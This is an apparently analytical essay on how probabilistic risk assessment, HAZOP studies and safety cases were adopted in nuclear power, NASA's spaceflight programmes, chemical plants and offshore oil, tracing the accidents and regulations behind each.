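In March 1972 Hanauer interviewed Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the new study. "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Hanauer wondered. His superiors worried more about what the study would find. According to a staff member's notes, the AEC's general manager thought it would "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, the most influential commissioner, resisted any calculation of deaths. "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it," he said. He also had the staff add a section comparing nuclear power with cars, aeroplanes and lifts. In May 1973, when he had hardly begun work on the fault trees, Rasmussen won the commissioners over with a rough estimate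 that the probability of a serious meltdown was one in a million.

Nearly 60 people worked on Rasmussen's study, which cost about $3 million and was the first to combine event trees and fault trees in one method. Their draft of August 1974 put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 17,000 per reactor per year, almost 60 times the figure that had reassured the commissioners. At that rate, a country with 100 reactors could expect one meltdown every 170 years. The team found that most meltdowns would do much less harm than WASH-740 had implied. The AEC had built its rules around spectacular accidents such as the rupture of a large pipe, but the team found that small leaks, human error and failures with a shared cause contributed more to the risk.

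The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then a new regulator, published the *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which engineers know as WASH-1400, in October of that year. The public mostly saw the executive summary, which had grown out of Ramey's comparisons. It was written partly as questions and answers, including whether a nuclear plant could explode like an atom bomb. The accompanying press release stated that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities. This compared figures that insurers could have checked, such as those for air crashes, with a nuclear figure that nobody could check.

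### The method survives its own review

Critics attacked the study so fiercely that in 1977 Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, asked for a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven outside experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the whole study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, called the method sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely and at a faster pace. But they criticized how Rasmussen's team had applied it, citing thin data, some incorrect statistics and inadequate treatment of failures that share a cause. They also found the study too hard to follow for outsiders to check it properly, and they were not convinced that fires and earthquakes added as little risk as Rasmussen's team had claimed.

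They could not tell whether the estimate for a meltdown was too high or too low, but they were certain that the study had understated its margin of error. Lewis repeated the point on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. The size of that margin matters when deciding whether reactors are safe enough. For illustration, if a figure of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, a country with 100 reactors might average one meltdown every 20 years or one every 2,000.

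On 18 January 1979 the NRC withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's executive summary and declared the study's overall risk figure unreliable, in a statement its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). Newspapers reported this as a repudiation of the whole study, but the statement also supported wider use of PRA. Instructions to the staff allowed them to use PRA to compare designs or rank possible accidents, but not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any decision.

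This division was sensible, though the staff seem to have heard mostly the rebuke. Tom Murley, whose notes recorded the AEC's hopes for the study, recalled "a chilling effect". *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by Wellock for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes PRA as dead at this point, "For two months." The documents suggest this is exaggerated, since the commissioners had just told their staff to keep using PRA. Wellock and Bartel both wrote for the regulator, which has an interest in presenting PRA as a success, and Wellock warns that histories of PRA tend to make its success look inevitable.

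### What the study had and had not foreseen of Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the main pumps in the secondary cooling system failed at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The backup pumps did not help because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure, a shared cause like the careless mechanic's mistake. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close, although the control panel indicated that it had. Cooling water escaped through the valve for more than two hours while the operators, misled by their instruments, turned off pumps that they needed. Part of the core melted. The containment building held nearly all of the radioactive material, and nobody outside received a significant dose.

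Rasmussen's team had identified the kind of accident that happened at Three Mile Island, but not the sequence of events. They had warned that a small leak could destroy a reactor, that operators' mistakes mattered, and that the containment would probably hold. But they had studied only two reactors, and the one that resembled Three Mile Island came from a different manufacturer. Their analysis of it did not include an operator misreading a meter and shutting off the pumps. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, point out that the study also left out poor diagnostic equipment in the control room, which they consider a main cause of the meltdown. Wellock uses the word "prophetically" to describe the study, which is too generous, because someone who had read all of WASH-1400 in 1978 could not have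 predicted what happened at Three Mile Island. The study did give excellent reasons to train operators for small leaks.

The NRC had known of those reasons since the 1974 draft. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither its researchers nor its regulators had adjusted their priorities to the findings on small leaks and human error. The agency had paid for a PRA and publicly defended its headline number, but it had made little use of the findings that could have changed what people did. The regulator's own use of PRA was therefore close to paper adoption.

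### How every plant came to have its own assessment

After the accident, official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman was describing PRA as important to licensing, new designs and inspections. From 1981 the nuclear industry paid for a large programme of studies, intended to head off new rules on severe accidents. The studies concluded that such accidents were very unlikely and would release less radiation than earlier work had suggested. Companies that had doubted PRA when it might frighten the public became keener on it as a defence against regulation.

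Other findings took longer to have any effect. WASH-1400 had identified a complete loss of electrical power as one of the more dangerous events, but the NRC did not issue a rule on it until 1988.

At about the same time, the NRC required every American nuclear plant to search its own design for weaknesses beyond the standard list of accidents. Youngblood and Dezfuli (2019) note in *Quantitative Risk Analysis Support to Decision-Making for New Systems* that the NRC set no official target for the results, but most plants reported a risk comfortably below the figure they thought it had in mind. They explain that honest analysts can arrive at such results because they work hardest on the parts of the model that raise the total, may count on equipment that would barely cope, and keep looking for reasons to lower a high estimate but stop refining once the answer looks good enough.

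In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement in favour of using PRA alongside the older rules in all regulatory matters, as far as the methods and data allowed. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, gave plant owners a practical reason to keep their models up to date. An owner who wants to change the terms of a licence, for instance to test a valve less often or to repair a pump without shutting down, can calculate how much the change would add to the yearly risk of a damaged core. The guide treats an increase of less than one in a million as very small. In 2004 the NRC also let owners relax special quality requirements for equipment that a risk assessment ranks as unimportant. These changes save owners money on tests and parts, and let a reactor keep earning during repairs that would otherwise require a shutdown.

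These savings bias which calculations plant owners bring to the NRC. Saul Levine, the AEC official who ran WASH-1400 day to day, had used it in 1975 to show that some rules were too strict and others too lax. Owners gain by submitting calculations that show a rule is too strict, so the NRC itself has to find most of the rules that are too lax.

Of the three forces, the accident seems to have mattered most at the start, because it vindicated a discredited study within weeks. The mandate gave each plant a risk model roughly a decade later, and the savings from using these models then gave owners a reason to maintain and improve them after the regulator had received its reports. The evidence for the accident's role is strong. The evidence for the role of savings is weaker, because it rests mainly on the order of events and owners' obvious interest in saving money. PRA also already had some support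 in 1979, since the commissioners had endorsed the method even while disowning the summary.

The change is still incomplete. Bartel wrote in 2016 that many regulations still followed the older approach, and that the NRC had not acted on a 2012 proposal to organise its whole system around risk. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 requires the NRC to make more use of risk assessment in licensing new types of reactor, and to have a system for doing so by the end of 2027.

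It is hard to establish whether any of this made reactors safer. A five-plant study that the NRC published in 1990 estimated a lower risk than WASH-1400 had, but it was another PRA. No American power reactor has melted down in the roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island, but the chance of that would have been 80% even if the risk had stayed at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

### The Apollo estimate

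Bell Labs developed fault trees in 1962 for the American missile programme, and NASA soon adopted them. NASA began to abandon them at about the time that nuclear engineers became interested. The usual explanation is a story about the Apollo programme, which NASA's 2002 guide to PRA introduced with the words "Legend has it". According to the story, somebody early in the programme asked for the probability of getting astronauts to the moon and back. A calculation "of some sort" produced a very low figure, which discouraged the agency so much that it made no more such calculations until after the Challenger accident.

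Later versions of the story are more definite but differ from one another. In the guide's second edition, NASA dropped the word "legend" and described the early estimates as "disappointingly low (and suspect)". Harry Jones, an engineer at a NASA research centre, gives three accounts. In Jones (2015), *Reliability and Failure in NASA Missions*, the German rocket engineer Robert Lusser multiplied the reliabilities of all the components, announced that Apollo would fail and went home to Germany. One of Jones's sources for this is Wikipedia. Jones (2019), *Space Program Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, instead describes a calculation by the team that planned the mission, which predicted that 30 astronauts would die before three came back safely. In this version, NASA's administrator stopped the work because "the numbers could do irreparable harm". Jones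 (2021), *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, adds a chance of success of "less than 5 percent".

"Legend" was probably a fair description of these accounts, which may describe three different calculations or one that changed in the retelling. NASA's turn away from numerical risk estimates is well established, and a pessimistic estimate likely contributed to it. The evidence for the administrator's motive is much weaker, because Jones quotes his words at second hand.

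Whoever made the estimate, it was badly wrong about the spacecraft that flew. Nine crews went to the moon and all nine returned. Even if each had had a 50% chance of getting back, the odds against nine safe returns would have been 511 to 1. Jones argues that Apollo did better than estimated because fear of the risk, and the fire that killed three astronauts on the launch pad in 1967, made everyone obsessively careful. That may be part of the explanation, but an estimate from the early 1960s also described a design that engineers then spent years improving, and it probably used pessimistic failure rates. NASA's engineers could reasonably conclude that such numbers were worthless, and Jones quotes the head of reliability and safety for Apollo as deciding that "Statistics don't count for anything".

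Instead of probabilities, NASA relied on failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), the method that took hospital teams about ten hours at a time. Engineers write down how each part of a system could fail and what would happen next. The method is structured and demanding, but it normally considers one failure at a time and need not include how likely each one is. An FMEA of the imaginary reactor would record that if either backup pump fails, the other takes over. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that FMEA and similar analyses had helped NASA find the shuttle's many hazards. But the agency could not reliably use them to tell which hazards were worst or to add up the risks.

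### One in 100,000

Shuttle managers had no calculation to check their beliefs about risk against, so they could believe more or less what they liked. Before the accident, a contractor looked at the history of solid-fuel rocket boosters and found that about 1 in 40 had failed. The NASA office that had paid for the study replaced this with 1 in 1,000, or even 1 in 10,000, citing "engineering judgment". Air Force reviewers found no quantitative justification for the change and thought the rate was about 1 in 100, based on the record. NASA's own analysis used 1 in 100,000.

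On 28 January 1986, a rubber seal in one of Challenger's boosters failed, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch. All seven astronauts died. Engineers had warned the night before that the weather was too cold for the seals. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, asked people at NASA how likely such a loss had been. Working engineers estimated around 1 in 100, and managers around 1 in 100,000. He also quoted a 1985 NASA document that described a difference in philosophy between space programmes with and without crews as "numerical probability usage versus engineering judgment". It used circular reasoning to conclude that the shuttle's chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0" because it carried people.

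Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th flight. If the risk had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, as managers claimed, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000. At 1 in 100 per flight, it would have been 22%. One accident can't establish the true risk, but this one was enough to discredit the managers' figure. NASA's chief engineer still defended it after the accident, again citing engineering judgement.

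A later NASA team used a PRA that drew on 30 years of flight experience to estimate the chance of losing the crew on the first shuttle flight, in 1981, at 1 in 12. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) reports that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes. If each of the 24 flights before the Challenger accident had carried that risk, the chance of completing all of them safely would have been about 12%. NASA had been lucky, and had taken its safe flights as proof of good engineering.

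### PRA comes back, slowly

The presidential commission also called for outsiders to audit how NASA assessed the shuttle's hazards. The National Research Council set up a committee, which worked for 14 months. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, an appendix to the committee's report, presented numbers as a way to decide which problems to tackle first. NASA then started to use PRA on the shuttle and the space station, but slowly. Ten years after the accident, the GAO, which investigates federal spending for Congress, was still reviewing NASA's efforts to adopt quantitative methods.

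The early results were too optimistic. One limited study put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 131 per flight, and another, in 1998, at 1 in 234. Around that time, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam insulation on the shuttle's fuel tank, to comply with a federal directive. More foam then began to break off and hit the shuttle. The retrospective analysis suggests that this change raised the total risk by about 80%.

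Foam punctured Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its way back to Earth in February 2003, killing another seven astronauts. The investigators concluded that NASA had never fixed the institutional failures behind the Challenger accident, and criticised its "reliance on past success as a substitute for sound engineering practices". NASA now had numerical risk estimates, but managers could still treat a hazard as normal because it had not yet killed anyone.

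The mandate followed in July 2004, when NASA (2004) required a full PRA for all human space flight, for launch vehicles and nuclear payloads, and for its most valuable missions. Managers of cheaper scientific missions could do a smaller PRA or none, but they had to record their decision and defend it to a management committee. If the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, the manager had to "consider" changing the project. The rule made PRA hard to avoid but left managers considerable freedom in how they responded to the results.

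Hamlin and colleagues describe NASA's shuttle risk assessment as it stood in 2009, after almost 200 engineers, astronauts and others had contributed. The estimated risk of losing a shuttle was 1 in 85 per flight, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. NASA had lost two shuttles in 129 flights, or 1 in 65, and the team regarded this as close agreement. The agreement is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the analysts knew about both accidents when they built it, and two losses in 129 flights are compatible with a true risk from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 530.

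The ranking of risks was more useful than the estimate of total risk. In the 2006 version of the model, launch debris was the greatest danger, at 1 in 250. By 2009 NASA had reduced foam loss and given crews ways to inspect and repair the shuttle in orbit, and the estimate for launch debris fell to 1 in 840. Meteoroids and orbital debris then ranked first, with 31% of the total risk, and the top ten scenarios together made up about three-quarters. According to *Use of PRA in Shuttle Decision Making Process*, managers first used the model to judge proposed upgrades and later consulted it in prelaunch reviews and during flights. By then the shuttle was close to retirement, and it was too late to change its basic design.

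In the 1960s, the AEC and NASA each shelved an unwelcome result. The AEC could not keep its result hidden, because a senator, a court, a rival agency and a lawyer all wanted something from the agency. NASA had no outside regulator, and nobody with power over it asked for a numerical risk estimate until 1986. The NRC took 16 years after Three Mile Island to issue its policy statement, and NASA took a similar 18 years after Challenger to issue its procedural requirements.

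### Accidents that nobody put on the list

Hanauer's first objection, that analysts can't think of everything, applies to any PRA. A PRA adds up the risks of the accidents on its list, so leaving one out makes the system look safer. Lewis and colleagues accepted that no list could be complete in a mathematical sense. Youngblood and Dezfuli ask readers to imagine estimating road deaths without statistics, by listing all the ways drivers might crash. Someone who had hardly ever driven would leave out many of them. Analysts can search systematically for scenarios, using methods such as the chemical industry's hazard and operability studies, but new rockets still tend to fail on their first few flights for reasons nobody had listed.

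Benjamin and colleagues tried to measure how much risk analysts miss. They estimated that when Challenger was lost, the shuttle's true risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown at the time. Total risk was about ten times the known risk for early Soviet Soyuz-family rockets, and about three times for the American Atlas. The Delta rocket, which engineers had developed from an earlier model by replacing its unreliable parts, had almost no risk beyond what was already known. Across these programmes, the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights, as engineers fixed each new problem as it appeared.

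They made the same comparison for reactors, counting three accidents with melted cores in about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is 1 per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the risk of 1 in 20,000 in the published version of WASH-1400. This is some evidence against an industry report written after the Lewis review. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* had argued that the study's figures could not understate the risk by as much as a factor of four and probably overstated it. The evidence is not conclusive, because Chernobyl's design was very different from the two American ones in the study, and because three or more accidents would still have happened by chance about 4% of the time if the true risk had been 1 in 20,000.

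A risk estimate that may be wrong by a factor of five is a poor basis for declaring something safe, but it can still be far better than the alternative. If the shuttle's real risk in 1986 was about 1 in 12, a PRA that missed four-fifths of it would have reported about 1 in 60, and managers would have had to explain why their own figure was more than 1,600 times lower. This comparison favors PRA slightly, because Benjamin and colleagues reconstructed the missing assessment from a model that included decades of later data. But the gap is so wide that the point would hold even for a much less accurate PRA.

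Defenders of PRA usually argue that it should be used to rank weaknesses, not to certify safety. The NRC's commissioners took roughly this position in 1979, and NASA's 2004 requirements also emphasised finding the largest contributors to risk. The argument is a good one because many errors affect the whole list in much the same way. If every failure rate is twice what the analysts assumed, the estimated total may be far off while the ranking stays about the same. But leaving out a scenario can change the ranking. An analyst who omits careless maintenance will rank adding a third pump above improving maintenance, however precise the calculations are.

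Youngblood and Dezfuli therefore want decision-makers to treat a risk figure as one part of a wider argument for safety, with its gaps stated clearly. They also want engineers to investigate every odd result in tests and in flight, not just the near misses, because many fatal faults first appear in a harmless form. Both of the shuttle's fatal faults had first appeared this way. Engineers had known for years that hot gas was getting past the booster seals, and foam had been striking the shuttle long before it punctured Columbia's wing.

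## Hazard studies and safety cases in chemical plants and offshore oil

A PRA leaves out any accident that nobody thought of. In the 1960s engineers at Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), a large British company, developed a way to search a plant's design for such accidents. In this method, called a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a small team goes through the drawings one pipe at a time and applies the same short list of words to each. No law required it, and ICI had used it for about ten years before outsiders could take a course in it. Governments made hazard studies compulsory only after a series of disasters. Britain later set a stricter requirement for offshore oil, where the operator of a platform must write a safety case, a documented argument that the platform is acceptably safe.

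### One pipe and three guide words

In a hypothetical plant, a pipe carries chemical B from a storage tank to a reactor, where it reacts with chemical A and gives off heat. A jacket of cold water cools the reactor. The designer, an instrument engineer, a future operator of the plant and a chair from outside the project sit down with the drawing. They write down that the pipe is meant to deliver ten cubic metres of B an hour. The chair then reads out the guide words. The team uses each word to find a deviation from the design's intention and discusses its causes and consequences (Mocellin, 2022, *Experimental methods in chemical engineering*).

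| Guide word | Possible cause | Consequence | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flow | The pump stops | A builds up in the reactor, and reacts all at once when B returns | A low-flow alarm |
| More flow | The control valve sticks open | The reaction produces heat faster than the jacket can remove it | A temperature sensor that closes the control valve |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops while the pressure is higher in the reactor than in the tank | A flows into the storage tank and reacts there, with nothing to cool it | A one-way valve |

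Two of these safeguards have flaws. If the control valve has stuck open, a sensor that works by closing the same valve is useless, so the team would ask for a separate shut-off valve. An operator who responds to the low-flow alarm by restarting the pump will cause the surge of heat described in the first row, so the alarm should also stop the supply of A. The one-way valve is reasonable, but such valves can jam, and the team might want a second barrier.

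The team records each recommendation and who must deal with it, then moves on to the next guide word and eventually the next pipe. Nobody has to estimate a probability. SCI's *Safety first* (2016) describes HAZOP as a "qualitative technique requiring intuition and good judgement". HAZOP sets the questions, but the quality of the answers depends on the team.

### A phenol plant built on the cheap

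When Trevor Kletz became a part-time safety officer at an ICI works in 1955, safety mostly meant guarding machinery and ordering protective clothing. According to tce's *Chemical Engineers Who Changed the World* (2012), he found the subject dull. Kletz later became HAZOP's best-known advocate, but he did not invent it. HAZOP grew out of "critical examination", a technique efficiency experts used to question every step of a job. Rausand (2005) dates HAZOP's beginnings to 1963.

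According to Kletz, ICI had cut the cost of a planned phenol plant so far that some people thought the design had lost something important. A production manager who had worked in the efficiency department wanted to know what was missing and where any extra money would do most good. SCI reports that three people studied the design for three days a week over four months. They found many hazards, but also many ways the plant would have run badly. Finding these operating problems gave the first users a commercial reason to keep using the method, because moving a valve on a drawing is much cheaper than moving it in a finished plant.

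Four months of meetings came to roughly 150 working days, which was a lot to ask of a project with a start-up date. Designers could also take the exercise as an insult, since their drawings had already been through the usual checks. We know these early objections largely from Kletz and other advocates, who repeated them in order to answer them. They replied that competent specialists each check their own part of a plant and miss problems between the parts. The imaginary reactor supports their argument, because its control valve and temperature sensor are both sensible choices and the fault appears only when someone considers them together.

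The complaint about time was harder to dismiss, and companies adapted the method to suit themselves. Lihou (1990) wrote that current HAZOP practice in various industries was sometimes very different from what the early papers had described. A company that reported using HAZOP might therefore have spent months in meetings or only looked briefly at the drawings.

### Disasters fill the classroom

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical plant at Flixborough in England and killed 28 people. Engineers had removed a cracked reactor from a row of six and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, which they sketched in chalk on the workshop floor. The pipe gave way two months later. That year the Institution of Chemical Engineers offered the first HAZOP course outside ICI, taught by ICI tutors, and SCI reports that it was fully booked. *ICI leadership in process safety in Australia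 1976 to 1996* describes how ICI's response to the explosion made Kletz a leading figure in the field worldwide. ICI and the industry's trade association published a guide to the method in 1977.

The Flixborough disaster was an odd reason to adopt HAZOP, because a study of the original design could not have covered a pipe that was added later. The plant needed a rule requiring engineers to study every modification as well, and such rules became standard.

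In July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical plant near Milan and spread dioxin over the town of Seveso. Nobody died at once, but the authorities evacuated hundreds of people and had tens of thousands of animals slaughtered. The European Community responded in 1982 with what is generally called the Seveso Directive, which made companies identify their major hazards and show the authorities what they were doing about them. It replaced the directive in 1996 and again in 2012.

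In December 1984 water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and the gas that escaped killed thousands of people. Investigators still disagree about how the water got in. The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the tank cool and a flare to burn off escaping gas. A HAZOP table would have listed both as safeguards, but managers had shut down the refrigeration, and the flare was out of service for repairs.

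The United States took another eight years to require hazard studies. After Bhopal, Congress first passed a law on emergency planning and public information. In 1990, a year after an explosion at a plastics plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 workers, Congress ordered the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to write a standard for preventing such accidents. OSHA issued the standard, Process Safety Management, in February 1992. It requires a team to analyse the hazards of each covered process, using HAZOP or another recognised method, and to update the analysis at least every five years. In 1996 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) added its Risk Management Program, which applies similar requirements to protect plants' neighbours.

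### Companies that moved early and companies that waited

OSHA gave existing plants until 1997 to finish their first hazard analyses, and accepted suitable ones that companies had completed since 1987. It evidently expected that some companies had already started on their own and that others would need a deadline.

Mocellin attributes the mass adoption of hazard analysis to the disasters of the 1970s and the public scrutiny that followed, which would mean that much of it came before the American mandate. ICI started even earlier, without a disaster or a law to prompt it. The companies that filled the 1974 course did so after a disaster but before any law on hazard studies. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many others waited for a legal requirement. Waiting probably also affected the quality of the studies, since a company that starts because of a deadline is usually studying a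 plant it has already built, where every recommended change is expensive.

The American safety consultants Hollcroft and Lyon describe companies of the second kind in *Top 10 Reasons Organizations Don't Perform Good Risk Assessments*. Some believe they have already assessed their risks informally. Others carry out an assessment just to have it documented, often with a small team under a dominant leader who wants to get it done. Hollcroft and Lyon write that companies still rarely assess risk thoroughly while designing something. They base this on their own experience, nearly 60 years combined, and not on a survey.

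Valves provide firmer evidence that many companies wait. In three American chemical disasters in 2019, workers could not stop the flow of flammable material because reaching the valves would have meant walking into a fire. One of the disasters, at a Philadelphia refinery, caused an estimated $750 million in damage. Equipment that closes such valves from a safe distance is well known, and industry guidance already covered it. The Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents but cannot issue rules, concluded in 2024 that companies had not consistently followed the guidance. It asked the industry's standard-setting body to make the wording mandatory and asked the EPA and OSHA to issue requirements. Bureaucracy Times' *Chemical Safety Board Renews Warning on Industrial Fire Safeguards* (2026) reports that neither regulator had satisfied the board more than two years later.

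### Piper Alpha and the operator's own argument

On 6 July 1988 a maintenance crew on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, removed a safety valve from a pump and covered the opening with a metal plate. The platform had a structured method, a written permit system, to stop anyone from using equipment under repair. That evening the other pump failed, and the night shift, which did not know the valve was missing, started the one under repair. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the public inquiry, found that staff had routinely departed from the permit procedure.

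Cullen also criticized the government. Its inspectors had visited the platform only weeks before and had noticed little wrong. They worked from prescriptive rules, which specified equipment such as lifeboats and fire pumps. A platform could comply with such rules and still have no good way to deal with a large gas fire beneath the living quarters, because the rules did not require one.

Cullen's 1990 report recommended that operators write a safety case for each installation. An operator had to identify what could cause a major accident, show how it controlled those dangers, and show that the crew would have a refuge that lasted long enough for them to escape. Cullen reasoned that the company knows its platform far better than a visiting inspector does, so it should do the analysis and be responsible for it. Britain had required something similar from large chemical sites since 1984, under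 the Seveso directive. The industry accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations, and regulations in 1992 made it illegal to run an installation unless the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, had accepted its safety case.

This arrangement deals with the gap in prescriptive rules, but it creates another problem because the company that wants permission to operate now writes the argument for granting it.

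### Nimrod and the case that assumed its conclusion

In September 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades. Contractors and officials had finished the aircraft's safety case only the year before.

*The Nimrod Review*, published by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, found that the people preparing the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for more than 30 years. They treated their task as documenting this. The main contractor had left more than 40% of the hazards it had identified unresolved, and the hazard that destroyed the aircraft had been rated less serious than it was. NASA's managers had reasoned the same way about the space shuttle, but without producing a safety case.

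Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose hazard-analysis method researchers have since applied to AI, thinks the task itself is the problem, because people asked to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will find some. She would rather ask them to show how it could fail, as the chair of a HAZOP does.

Defenders of safety cases reply that Nimrod's was a bad one. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who helped to develop a widely used way of diagramming safety arguments, had warned in 2008 about cases that engineers write too late to affect the design and that nobody reads. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases. He recommended that the people who run a system write its case and keep it short, and that everyone call it a "risk case" to discourage people from assuming the system is safe.

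The defenders are partly right, because anyone who looked could have found the unresolved hazards in the documents. Confidence based on 30 safe years is harder to challenge when nobody has written it down. But documents help only if someone checks them and has the power to say no. An oil company cannot operate a platform until an outside regulator accepts its safety case, whereas the Ministry of Defence both flew the Nimrod and decided whether it was fit to fly. Leveson's objection is also partly right, since even a strict regulator mostly sees the hazards that the operator has chosen to write about.

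### Texas City and Deepwater Horizon

The 1992 American rule had been in force for 13 years when BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, exploded on 23 March 2005. Operators restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which overflowed through a vent stack and ignited. The blast killed 15 contract workers in and around temporary trailers nearby and injured 180 people.

The refinery had most of the required paperwork. The Chemical Safety Board found that the unit's hazard analyses had not dealt properly with an overfilled tower, although the guide word "more" should lead analysts to consider too high a level. BP's own rules called for a safety review before start-up, but nobody carried one out. Managers had certified each year that the operating procedures were up to date when they were not. BP judged the site's safety largely by its rate of personal injuries, such as falls and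 cuts, which is a poor measure of explosion risk. Federal inspectors seldom made the detailed visits that might have exposed these problems.

Five years later the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well, killing 11 people. Cement at the bottom of the well had failed to keep oil and gas out. Hollcroft and Lyon quote BP's internal investigators, who had "not seen evidence of a documented risk assessment regarding annulus barriers", meaning the cement seal around the well's steel lining. At Texas City, by contrast, there were assessments, but they were weak.

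Hollcroft and Lyon go too far when they call the missing assessment one of the eight key causes of the accident. BP listed the failure of the cement instead, and a team could have assessed the cement and still approved it. Hollcroft and Lyon also cite a study by the manufacturer Owens Corning, which reportedly found that 65% of serious incidents had no previous risk assessment. But if 65% of all the company's jobs also had no assessment, that figure would suggest that assessments made no difference.

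### What accident counts can show

Major accidents are so rare that it is very difficult to tell whether any of these rules prevent them. New Jersey requires plants to consider safer technologies, and its chemical and refining plants have between zero and two reportable accidents a year. If the average were one a year and a new rule halved it, regulators would need more than 40 years of records before the rule and another 40 after it to have a good chance of detecting the improvement.

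The EPA has drawn different conclusions from such figures. In 2019 it noted that states and localities with rules like New Jersey's had accident rates no lower than the national rate, and concluded that a national rule would probably not work. In 2022 it decided, more reasonably, that New Jersey's numbers were too small to show anything.

The larger national figures are also hard to interpret. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) counts 147 accidents at 12,396 registered facilities in 2014, and 81 at 11,510 in 2023. The rate fell by about 41%, from 11.9 to 7.0 per 1,000 facilities. Hazard studies may have contributed, but so may newer equipment, the closure of bad plants or less complete reporting. There is no comparable group of plants not covered by the rules.

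By contrast, Inside Climate News' *Chemical Accidents Rise, Analysis Shows, as Trump Administration Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* describes an analysis in which the watchdog group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility counted 83 accidents in 2021 and 131 in 2025. The group used reports to the Chemical Safety Board, which cover different accidents and years from the counts above. Companies have had to file these reports only since 2020, so some of the rise may come from companies learning to comply.

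Britain has had no offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but Piper Alpha was the only one in the 21 years of North Sea production up to then. Even if safety had not improved and such disasters still happened once every 21 years on average, the chance of avoiding another until now would be about one in six. Gas leaks would be a better measure because they are common enough to count, but the regulator began recording them systematically only in 1992, as a result of Cullen's report, so there is no good baseline from before.

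### How long a mandate lasts

The core American rules are more than 30 years old and have outlasted most people's memory of Bhopal. Later additions have been much less durable. In 2013 a fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, killed 15 people, and President Obama ordered a review of chemical safety. The EPA issued stronger rules in January 2017, a week before he left office. They included outside audits after accidents and a requirement for some industries to analyse safer technologies. According to EPA's *Common Sense Approach to Chemical Accident Prevention Proposed Rule* (2026), most of the new provisions never took effect, and the agency rescinded or changed some of them in 2019 and restored many in 2024. In February 2026 it proposed to remove much of the 2024 rule. Minovi, who has campaigned for stronger rules for six years, compares the process to "ping pong" in *EPA, "Common Sense" is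 Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (2026).

Existing plants would no longer have to analyse safer technologies or, in some cases, install them. The EPA would either drop the 2024 requirement for outside audits or limit it to plants with two accidents in five years. It expects companies to save about $235 million to $242 million a year, and argues that it has no specific data showing that the 2024 requirements prevent accidents. It also cites the decline in accidents up to 2023 as a sign that existing programmes were working. In Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a group of former EPA staff replied that the accident figures predate the main 2024 provisions and so cannot show that those provisions are unnecessary. That is correct, but for the same reason the figures cannot show that the provisions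 would work, and many of the provisions do not take effect until May 2027.

Fading memory does not explain this history very well. The EPA published its 2019 rollback within weeks of an explosion at Port Neches, Texas, the third disaster that year involving unreachable valves. In May 2026 an overheating tank forced more than 50,000 people from their homes in Garden Grove, California. Scientific American's *Why chemical plant disasters could become more common in the U.S* (2026) reports that a tank ruptured at a Washington state paper mill the same week, causing deaths and leaving nine workers missing. In June an EPA spokesperson still called the 2024 rule "nonsensical and burdensome".

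The reversals follow changes of president more closely than they follow accidents. Delay makes the rules easier to reverse. The 2017 rule came more than three years after the explosion in West, Texas, and the 2024 rule gave companies three years to comply with its main provisions, so both times a new administration took office before most plants had changed anything. The older rules had time to become part of ordinary work, and even the present proposal aims to bring the EPA's requirements closer to OSHA's 1992 standard.

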